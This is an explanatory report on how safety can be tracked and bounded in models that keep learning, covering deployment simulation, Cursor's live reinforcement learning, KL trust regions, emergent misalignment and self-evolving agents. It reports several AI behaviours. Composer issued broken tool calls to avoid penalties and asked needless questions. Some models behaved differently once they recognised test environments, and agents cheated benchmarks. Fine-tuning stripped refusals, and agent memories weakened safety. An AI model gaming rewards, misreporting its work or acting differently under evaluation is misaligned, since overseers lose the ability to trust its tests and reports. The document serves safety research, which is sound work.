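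In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing the results of tools or producing disallowed sexual content. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release and revised them after the release, but before looking at the real rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

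One advantage of simulated conversations is that the model is unlikely to classify them as tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations.

The best-known result is that the simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases, or 92%. OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble in the past, got 7 of the 13 right. The 13 cases were selected from 27, covering nine categories of disallowed content across three changes of model, because the real rate in them changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Over all 27, the simulation was right 20 times, or 74%. For large changes across every tracked category, including deception and other misaligned behaviour, it was right 84% of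 the time. A developer can't know before a launch which rates will change a lot, and so can't tell which predictions the higher accuracy applies to.

Forecasting a rate is harder than forecasting whether it will rise or fall. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Overall, their forecasts for that model were no better than assuming that no rate would change from the previous model's, although they were closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000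 messages.

Sycophancy is not among the 20 categories. The closest is emotional reliance, in which a model encourages harmful dependence on itself. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, slightly below the previous model's actual rate of 12.6, but GPT-5.4's actual rate was 32.1. The study also covered only "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, whereas most of the small style updates in the 2026 release notes were to the Instant models.

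The method might still have caught the GPT-4o fault. People noticed the sycophancy within days, so it was not too rare to detect, and the automated audit might have found it even without a category for it. Williams and colleagues found that the audit would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. However, the new model writes only one reply, after a history written by the old model, so the method could understate flattery that builds up over a conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but those experiments did not measure sycophancy. OpenAI would also have had to decide how much sycophancy was acceptable.

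For a step limit, the real rates in the study are as useful as the forecasts. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 replies, only 13% more often than GPT-5.2 but about twice as often as GPT-5, so the size of the step depends on the reference checkpoint. In the typical category, rates varied more while a single model was in use under the same name than between one model and the next, though the largest changes tended to come with new models. OpenAI was adjusting system prompts and other settings during these periods, and people's questions were changing too, so the study cannot separate the causes.

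## A coding assistant retrained on its users several times a day

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has updated models several times a day by training them on its users' reactions, whereas OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times a year. Cursor described the method in a September 2025 post about Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and a March 2026 post about Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code for the user.

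Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. When Tab shows a suggestion, the programmer either accepts it by pressing the Tab key or continues without it. Cursor turns these reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely, and releases the new checkpoint to users to collect the next batch of reactions. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, or about 25 to 33 million requests if they arrive evenly through the day.

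Cursor updates its model this often because its training method, policy gradient, needs data from the current version. The method uses a sample of the model's own actions and the rewards they earned to estimate how to change the weights, and this estimate is valid only for the model that produced the sample. After each update, Cursor needs reactions to the new version before it can properly make another.

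The post illustrates the reward with a simple scheme: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with probability p of acceptance then has an average reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, but the result fits the example. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the gain came from withholding suggestions that people would have rejected, which is closer to a change in propensity than in capability.

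### Composer's five-hour cycle

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the same process for the agent. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites and deploys it if they show no significant regressions. The whole cycle takes about five hours, which allows up to 34 new checkpoints a week.

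Cursor reported that in A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The post does not give the number of checkpoints this took. Named releases brought more visible gains. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 44.2 for Composer 1.5 and 61.3 for Composer 2 on CursorBench, a private benchmark that Cursor built from its own engineers' work.

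CursorBench is also one of the tests that each live checkpoint must pass. According to the technical report, Cursor also tests how well the model handles ambiguous requests and interruptions, follows instructions, writes good code, and leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question. These tests are sensible for a coding product, but none of them measures whether the model will write malware or try to get around limits on its access.

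The tests seem to compare each checkpoint with the one before it, since their stated purpose is to catch an update that is worse than the previous version. The model could therefore decline slowly through losses that are each too small to distinguish from noise. Cursor would probably notice if its users were getting worse code, and the rewards discourage that kind of decline anyway. But the rewards don't protect behaviour that neither they nor the tests measure.

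A full evaluation before every deployment would be impractical because METR typically needs a week or two to measure a time horizon, and Composer could go through 34 to 67 checkpoints in that time. Cursor could evaluate one saved checkpoint in depth while the live model kept changing, but the results would apply to the live model only if something limited how much it could differ from that checkpoint.

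Test results can also mislead. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said the model could sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaved differently in the simulated one. Training on live users removes this mismatch from training, but a test before deployment still has to simulate the user. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson described agents that cheated on public benchmarks by searching a project's version history, or the web, for the answers. Cursor responded by removing the history during tests and restricting which sites the agents could reach.

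### Broken tool calls and too many questions

Reward gaming, or reward hacking, means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from Composer's live training.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken calls, so these calls never earned a negative reward. Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

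The second case was more gradual. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

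A single extra question from the agent looks harmless and may be the right response. The trend over many checkpoints revealed the problem, which makes this a small documented case of cumulative drift in propensity. Some of Cursor's other measurements could have improved during the drift. If an agent avoids risky edits, a larger share of the edits it still makes will probably stay in the code, and it should do well on a test of whether it leaves code alone.

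Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward gaming more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users object when the agent fails them. This argument is persuasive for faults that users notice and dislike, but it doesn't apply when the user is happy and someone else is harmed. A person who asks for malware and gets it will accept the edit, as in the CodeBot thought experiment. Cursor has reported nothing of this kind, but its published rewards would not discourage it.

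### Other products that learn from their users

Meta has used a slower version of the loop for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the chat model, eight of which Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024. After each deployment, Meta gathered user conversations and human judgements, trained reward models on them, then trained the next chat model. Seven of the eight deployed versions increased engagement over the baseline in seven-day A/B tests, with engagement depth rising by up to 19.4%.

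The Meta team explicitly chose update steps that were "large enough to ensure progress but small enough to avoid overfitting". Overfitting here means learning quirks of the reward models instead of what people like. Meta also consistently asked its annotators whether a response was a false refusal, meaning the model had declined something it should have answered. Training against false refusals makes sense for a chat product, but over 15 versions it could weaken refusals that ought to stay. That possibility is a reason to measure refusals against a fixed starting point, though it isn't evidence that they weakened, and Meta ran safety checks throughout.

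Cursor's user data now also helps train larger models. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bought Cursor and released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. According to Cursor, the two companies trained it together on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including real interactions between developers and agents. They also trained the later Grok 4.7 together, with a larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run. These are ordinary named releases, so the companies can test each one before users get it. By November, Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok in the menu of models. It is unclear whether Composer's five-hour loop is still running.

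RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* gives other developers instructions for an open-source version of the loop. This version counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds. None of the other products described here replaces its model as often as Cursor did.

### How training limits each step

Reinforcement learning can fail badly if a model changes too much at once, because the estimate of how to improve it is based on the old version's behaviour and becomes unreliable as the new version diverges from the old. Many training methods therefore try to keep each new version within a "trust region" around the previous one, which is already a kind of step limit.

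The best-known method is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. For each token in a sampled answer, PPO calculates the ratio

r = (new model's probability of the token) / (old model's probability of the token).

It also estimates an advantage, A, which is positive if the choice turned out better than expected and negative if it turned out worse. Training then maximises the average of

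min[r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A].

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. Once a good token has become 20% more likely, making it even more likely doesn't increase the training objective further.

Each round's new model becomes the old model for the next round, so the limit applies to each round separately, not to the total change. A token whose probability rose by 20% every round would go from one in a million to one in a hundred in 51 rounds without any round exceeding the limit.

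The other common device is a KL penalty, which subtracts a charge for moving away from a reference model. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, training maximises the average of

reward − β × KL(current model ‖ reference model).

The number β sets how strongly the penalty discourages the model from moving away from the reference, which is often a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. Penalizing distance from that fixed starting point limits cumulative drift, which PPO's clipping does not do.

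However, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. In theory, the best model under this formula multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, a highly rewarded answer can become up to about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as under the reference model.

Developers also move the reference. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference is usually static but can be an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a paper on safer training, uses the previously fine-tuned checkpoint as the reference in every round after the first. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty can come to dominate as training goes on, which slows progress, so its developers periodically replace the reference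 with a recent snapshot. It also notes that other recent work drops the penalty altogether.

Each reset of the reference model weakens the limit on total change by an amount that can be calculated. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the fact that, if the rewards stay the same and every round reaches its best point, i rounds with a fresh reference each time lead to the same model as one round with a penalty of β/i against the original. After ten rounds, the penalty for moving away from the original model is effectively a tenth of what it was. In the experiments, resetting the reference gave better results than keeping the penalty fixed or gradually lowering it. A developer who cares mainly about performance therefore has a good reason to reset the reference, even though this removes the one part of the method that limits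 total change.

Neither of Cursor's posts mentions PPO or a KL limit. The Composer 2 report describes a KL term that regularises, or restrains, the training, but does not identify the reference model. An outsider therefore can't tell whether anything in Composer's live training limited how far the model moved in total.

### A hundred updates of 1%

Pinsker's inequality converts KL divergence into a guarantee about probabilities. It uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any one outcome or group of outcomes. The inequality is

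total variation ≤ √(KL/2).

Suppose each update has a KL divergence of 0.0002 from the version before. Half of that is 0.0001, and its square root is 0.01, so no outcome's probability can change by more than one percentage point per update. In the worst case these changes add up, so the bound is two percentage points after two updates and 100 after 100 updates. By then the bound guarantees nothing, because no probability can change by more than 100 points. Composer would reach this point in about three weeks at one update every five hours. Tab would reach it in six to eight days at one update every 1.5 to 2 hours.

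Both timescales assume a KL of 0.0002 per update, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, not one Cursor has published. Larger updates use up the guarantee sooner. Schulman and colleagues measured a KL of about 0.02 for the first update in one simulated robot task. An update of that size allows a change of up to 10%, so ten would use up the guarantee.

Even without the guarantee, the model may not have changed completely. In the bell-curve example used earlier for KL divergence, 100 equal shifts of this size produce a total variation of about 68% if they all go in the same direction, and about 8% if they go in unrelated directions. Training on a steady reward probably falls somewhere between, since the reward shifts the model in a consistent direction while noise in the data adds unrelated shifts. Capping the KL from a fixed reference checkpoint at 0.02 would guarantee a total variation of at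 most 10% from that checkpoint after any number of updates.

Long answers weaken the guarantee even for one update. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token. If each token contributes 0.0002 on average, an answer of 10,000 tokens has a KL of 2, and Pinsker's inequality again allows a change of 100%. In Robinson's account, a long agent session can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. A limit that is tight for each token may therefore guarantee nothing about the agent's behavior over a whole session.

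### Why closeness does not protect refusals

Researchers designed trust regions to keep training stable. Schulman and colleagues developed PPO to avoid destructively large updates, and tested it on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that random behaviour earned 0 and the best result earned 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same training without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39. The KL penalty against a fixed reference is meant to stop a model from exploiting errors in the reward, which is closer to a safety goal but still concerns the tasks in training.

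The original theory's guarantee of steady improvement depends on the largest KL divergence in any situation the model might meet. Practical methods instead use the average over the situations in the training data, since nobody can check every possible prompt. The average is good enough for most training purposes, but it can stay small even if the model's behavior reverses completely on rare requests.

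Suppose one request in 100,000 asks for help with something dangerous, and an update cuts the model's refusal rate on those requests from 99% to 1%. The KL divergence on such a request, counting only whether the model refuses, is about 4.5. Averaged over all requests, it is 0.000045, less than a quarter of the 0.0002 allowed for a single update. If the training data contain no such requests, the measured change is zero, but the refusal rate can still fall because the same weights produce every answer and fine-tuning on a narrow task can alter behaviour well outside it.

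PPO does not directly limit even the average, because it uses only the sampled tokens, which *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as a noisy, single-sample stand-in for the true divergence. Clipping also does not strictly bound the ratio, as *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) points out, because it only removes the incentive to go past the range.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, propose replacing PPO's limit on the probability ratio with one that measures divergence more directly. They argue that PPO is too strict about rare tokens and too lenient about common ones. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, far outside the usual range, though the increase is only about 0.1 percentage points. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of about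 0.81, which is within the range, though its probability has dropped by 19 percentage points. Their method relaxes the limit in the first case and tightens it in the second, and it made training faster and more stable in their experiments.

The first case may be more worrying for safety. If the rare token begins an answer that the model should refuse to give, a hundredfold rise in its probability matters much more than a slightly less predictable choice of phrase. A trust region that works better for training can therefore work less well as a step limit for safety.

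Developers could adapt these tools by keeping a fixed reference checkpoint, measuring the KL divergence on a separate set of dangerous requests, and acting on the worst result instead of the average. This would catch the reversal in the example above if someone had thought to include that kind of request.

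## Experiments in which small amounts of training change behaviour widely

A developer can easily measure how much it has trained a model by recording the compute spent, the number of examples used and the distance the weights moved. A limit on any of these would be simple to apply to a model like Composer, because nobody would have to test every checkpoint. But the limit would be useful only if the amount of training predicted how much behaviour changed, and in experiments since 2023 it has been a poor predictor.

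### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers meant only to make models more useful. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, the share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. A second dataset, Dolly, had a slightly smaller effect.

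Extra passes through the Alpaca dataset sometimes left the rate of harmful answers unchanged, possibly because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. The content of the training data mattered much more than the quantity. Ten explicitly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20. With Llama-2, ten such examples and five weight updates were enough to raise the rate from 0.3% to 50%.

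Training on the harmless datasets also weakened refusals more on some subjects than on others. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected, so a short test on other subjects could have made the same update look fairly safe.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), which cites the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, mentions answers that recommended violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated human eradication. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of refusals, after which a model still does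 what the user asks. Matching models trained on secure code did not show emergent misalignment.

The effect was real, but the best-known figure, a 20% rate of misaligned answers, was inflated. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it came from eight questions picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

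*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For each subject, the researchers wrote 6,000 questions with correct answers and 6,000 with wrong ones. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the wrong answers, but not after training on the same number of correct answers on the same subject.

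They also kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. At 5%, the model still scored zero on the misalignment tests, but an internal pattern of activity associated with toxic characters had already strengthened, so a developer relying on those tests would not have detected a step.

Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change to the weights that would produce the effect, going down to a rank-1 adapter, which alters one weight matrix by the product of a single column and a single row. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, that means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the work, models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time.

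An adapter with few adjustable numbers can still move the weights a long way, because training multiplies its effect by a scaling factor. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a factor of 256 when they rebuilt this setup with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a dataset of risky financial advice, and they did get misalignment. Turner and colleagues had also reported a sharp transition during training, visible as a sudden turn in the direction in which the adapter was changing. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn around step 200 of the first round, but not in later rounds, and it did not consistently match the changes in behaviour. This makes the turn doubtful as a trigger for re-evaluation.

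### The same training in different models

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models, training each on 5,400 examples of insecure code and comparing it with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned, as it had in earlier work. Of the open models, only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one run.

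Their saved checkpoints show that the effect can build up unevenly. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run of about 40 steps, the model had learned 93% of the coding task after eight steps, with little change in alignment. Alignment then deteriorated sharply. In five of the seven runs that showed misalignment, stopping early avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of the task skill. They had no access to checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, to 3% of its usual value. With the same training examples, this removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of the task performance.

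That is encouraging, but it may not work everywhere. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

Domingues and colleagues ran the largest comparison across datasets, training eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment and using the same procedure throughout. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and left out questions on the subject of the training. Their score is the increase in the rate of bad behaviour after fine-tuning, divided by the largest increase possible. A model that misbehaved 20% of the time before training and 60% afterwards would score 0.5, because the rate rose by 40 percentage points out of a possible 80.

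Averaged over the datasets, scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. A limit on the number of examples would have treated the two models' training as equal steps. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since the model also dropped nearly seven points on capability tests. Qwen's score may be near zero partly because of its design, since the adapters did not reach one of the main pathways in most of its layers. Without those two models, the scores still range from 0.079 to 0.306.

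Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, they found no clear relationship with model size. The two newest models were the least affected, which could mean that developers are getting better at preventing this, but two models are weak evidence.

### Good data can cure the problem or hide it

Mixing safety examples into the training data partly prevents the rise in harmfulness. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 21.8% instead of 31.8%. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, which was no further improvement and still about four times the rate before training.

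Emergent misalignment may be harder to reverse than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and lowered its misalignment score to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. Rao and colleagues saw an even faster recovery, after about 40 examples of safe financial advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Wang and colleagues used different data and a different model, so this doesn't refute their result, but it shows that a superficial feature of the data can make a model appear to have recovered.

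In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the instructions asked for answers in a code template like those in the training data, 22.3% of answers were misaligned if 20% of the data was insecure code, and 25.0% if 90% was. Further training on as many as 10,000 good conversations did not fully remove the effect either. The good data had also taught the model to largely confine its misbehaviour to prompts that resembled the insecure code data.

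Another remedy, inoculation prompting, tells the model in its training examples that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting, so that it is less likely to generalise the behaviour to other settings. In *Shallow Beliefs*, inoculation kept the misalignment scores of models that learned to game their rewards during training close to those of models that had never learned to do so. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the inoculating statement could still trigger misalignment, though less often when the training used the model's own answers or included its reasoning.

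All these remedies may be worth using. The difficulty for a step limit is that a developer could apply a remedy, repeat the old tests and wrongly conclude that the model has not changed since the reference checkpoint.

### Agents that change without any training

Memory is an even harder case for a limit on training, because an agent's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of software tasks and record strategies that had helped. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its input. The share of requests on which the attack succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

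In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on seven models a memory of harmless tasks only, and all seven became more likely to carry out harmful requests. When the agents kept learning as they worked, the rate for GPT-4o on harmful browser tasks rose from 37% to 51%, and for Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 17% to 22%. To test whether longer inputs alone weakened refusals, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The rates were then 38% and 17%, so the content of the memories was responsible for the increase. The memories described how to complete tasks, which seems to have made the agents more inclined to act. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

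A single entry may be enough to change an agent's behaviour. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, after which its safety dropped sharply. The logs showed that shortly before the drop, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. Each test had only ten questions, so exactly how the agent's safety changed over time is uncertain, but the logs make it believable that this conclusion caused the drop.

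Agents can also write their own tools and reuse them. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks in which a tool made for the first task might be unsafe in the second. On average, 65.5% of the attempts were unsafe. They did not report how often agents without a stored tool failed, so the result shows that the tools are often insecure, but not that reusing them makes an agent worse.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of personal-assistant agents in which only one agent could rewrite its operating rules, memory procedures or tools after each task. The self-updating agents failed 43.9% of the final safety tests and their partners failed none. This gap greatly overstates the effect of self-updating, because the researchers had searched for cases in which only the self-updating agent failed. Across all the candidate cases they tried, the self-updating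 agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and their partners failed 833 (24%). These candidates also came from a search for failures, so neither percentage is a rate to expect in ordinary use.

In the final tests, the self-updating agents also completed more tasks, 47.2% against 35.7%. One of their tools removed private details only if the caller asked. A company that judged updates by task completion would have approved most of these changes.

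### How far the laboratory results carry

Most of the dramatic results come from data that researchers chose because it was bad. No responsible developer would train a commercial assistant on thousands of pieces of deliberately wrong medical advice. When Domingues and colleagues trained the same models on the same questions with good answers, the change in behaviour was close to zero. Many updates presumably don't affect safety, and Qi and colleagues' finding about harmless data comes from 2023 models.

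The spread is also more predictable than it first seemed. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the answers tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the layer of each model where the relationship was strongest, but the relationship held across many layers. Testers could use these distances to choose which prompts to check before an update is released.

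Continual learning, however, makes the evidence about bad data less reassuring. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that developers can now remove harmful examples before training, whereas a model that learns on the job would learn from whatever the job rewards. Composer's broken tool calls were a small example of a model learning to game its reward. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose when models began to game their rewards, but not in runs where they never learned to do so. When Wang and colleagues studied reward gaming on real coding tasks, however, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. Cursor has not reported deception, sabotage of oversight or broad misalignment in Composer.

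### What compute, examples and weight distance miss

Compute is the worst of the three measures for this purpose. One fine-tuning run on 5,400 examples was enough to misalign DeepSeek-V3.1. At a generous 1,000 tokens each, those examples come to 5.4 million tokens. If the model had originally trained on 10 trillion tokens, a developer would need more than 600,000 such runs to add a third of the original training compute, which is the EU's threshold for treating a modified model as a new one. Measuring compute would also miss changes to an agent's memory, which use no training compute.

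Counting training examples is not a reliable way to limit changes in behaviour, because the effect of the examples depends on their content and sometimes on their format. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The change of format reduced the misalignment caused by training on these examples by 52.5% on average. A count also leaves out the learning rate, which accounted for most of the difference for GPT-4o.

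The distance the weights move reflects the learning rate but ignores direction. Measuring movement along a direction that leads to misalignment would address this, but that direction can differ with the training data. Li and colleagues found that such directions were similar for models trained on medical and financial advice but almost unrelated for models trained on medical advice and insecure code. Using the insecure-code direction to correct a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse.

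The size of a change depends on how it is measured. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added artificial noise to the internal representations that a toxicity filter reads, and reported that a drift of 2% left the filter no more accurate than guessing. But by their formula for random noise, the 2% applies to each of 896 coordinates. Together these make a large shift, about 60% as long as the original representation (0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6). The researchers caution that real updates may behave differently. The experiment is still a reason to retest such a filter after an update, but it doesn't establish how much drift is safe.

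A developer can reasonably treat a large amount of training as a trigger for evaluation, but a small amount is not a reason to skip behavioural tests. A single behavioural score may not be enough either. Across the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions, but raised their measure of discrimination by an average of 0.18. Measuring several tendencies separately, as the instrument for detecting disposition drift does, would be more likely to reveal that change.

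## Proposals for evaluating and bounding systems that keep learning

The amount of training is a poor guide to changes in behaviour, so a developer has to test behaviour directly. This is manageable when there is one current model. But suppose a company gives a personal assistant to a million people, and each copy writes its own notes and adjusts a small private set of weights as it learns about its user. By the second day there would be a million different assistants, none identical to the one evaluators tested. Asking each one 1,000 questions would produce a billion answers to grade, and the results would be out of date almost immediately.

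Chan, who imagines half of all adults worldwide having such an assistant, suggests that the seriousness of the problem depends on the number of models and the frequency and size of their updates. A step limit restricts only the size of the updates.

### Profiles and trajectories

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) accept that nobody can test a continually learning system after every change. They propose that evaluators study how the system is likely to develop, as well as the version first released. This is a position paper and reports no experiments.

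The programme describes a system by its behavioural profile, a list of capabilities and propensities such as how far ahead it can plan, how much it can help with chemical synthesis, how honest it is and what it refuses. The system's full internal state, including its weights, memories and the conversation so far, would be too large to interpret and impossible to compare across systems. Psychologists similarly describe people by stable traits rather than by everything that has happened to them. The profile leaves out individual facts, such as a stored password, and permissions, such as access to a tool, though both can matter a great deal. For example, an assistant becomes more dangerous once its user connects it to a bank account, even if its profile stays the same.

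A trajectory is the profile's path over time. The profile after turn t of session s is b(s,t), which is constant for a frozen model. In the imagined product, a million trajectories start from the same point and spread out. Each assistant influences its own trajectory, because its answers affect what its user asks next.

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning by where the system keeps what it has learned. In-context learning lasts for one session. Storage-based learning writes to notes or documents that later sessions can read. Parameter-based learning changes the system itself, usually its weights. The imagined assistant uses all three. Notes and weight changes can be private to one user or shared by everyone. Cursor's updates to Composer were shared, so there was a live checkpoint to test. But sharing also means a harmful lesson learned from one user can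 reach all the others.

Changing one of a model's traits can change others, as in emergent misalignment. The paper cites a milder case in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality also made it mention goblins more often.

### Sandboxes and forecasts

Before release, evaluators would put many copies of the system through long series of interactions in a sandbox, where nothing it does has real consequences. They could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to its answers, or let the system choose what to do next. The system would learn from each round as it would in real use. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning, run ordinary tests, record the profile and switch learning back on. Chan worries, among other things, that a system could learn the tests when it is evaluated repeatedly. The pause should prevent this, but the system could still recognise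 the sandbox and behave differently there.

The recorded trajectories would show which profiles the system can reach, how often ordinary use leads to bad ones, and how much effort an attacker would need to push it towards them. They would also serve as training data for a monitor for use after release. Each example would pair a state and the interactions that followed it with the profile that evaluators then measured. The monitor would learn to forecast how a deployed assistant's profile will change, with a stated uncertainty, and to raise an alarm when an assistant becomes hard to predict or someone seems to be manipulating it. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to an existing model of this kind, but it forecasts only how behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in a context window, not how it changes over months as notes and weights are updated.

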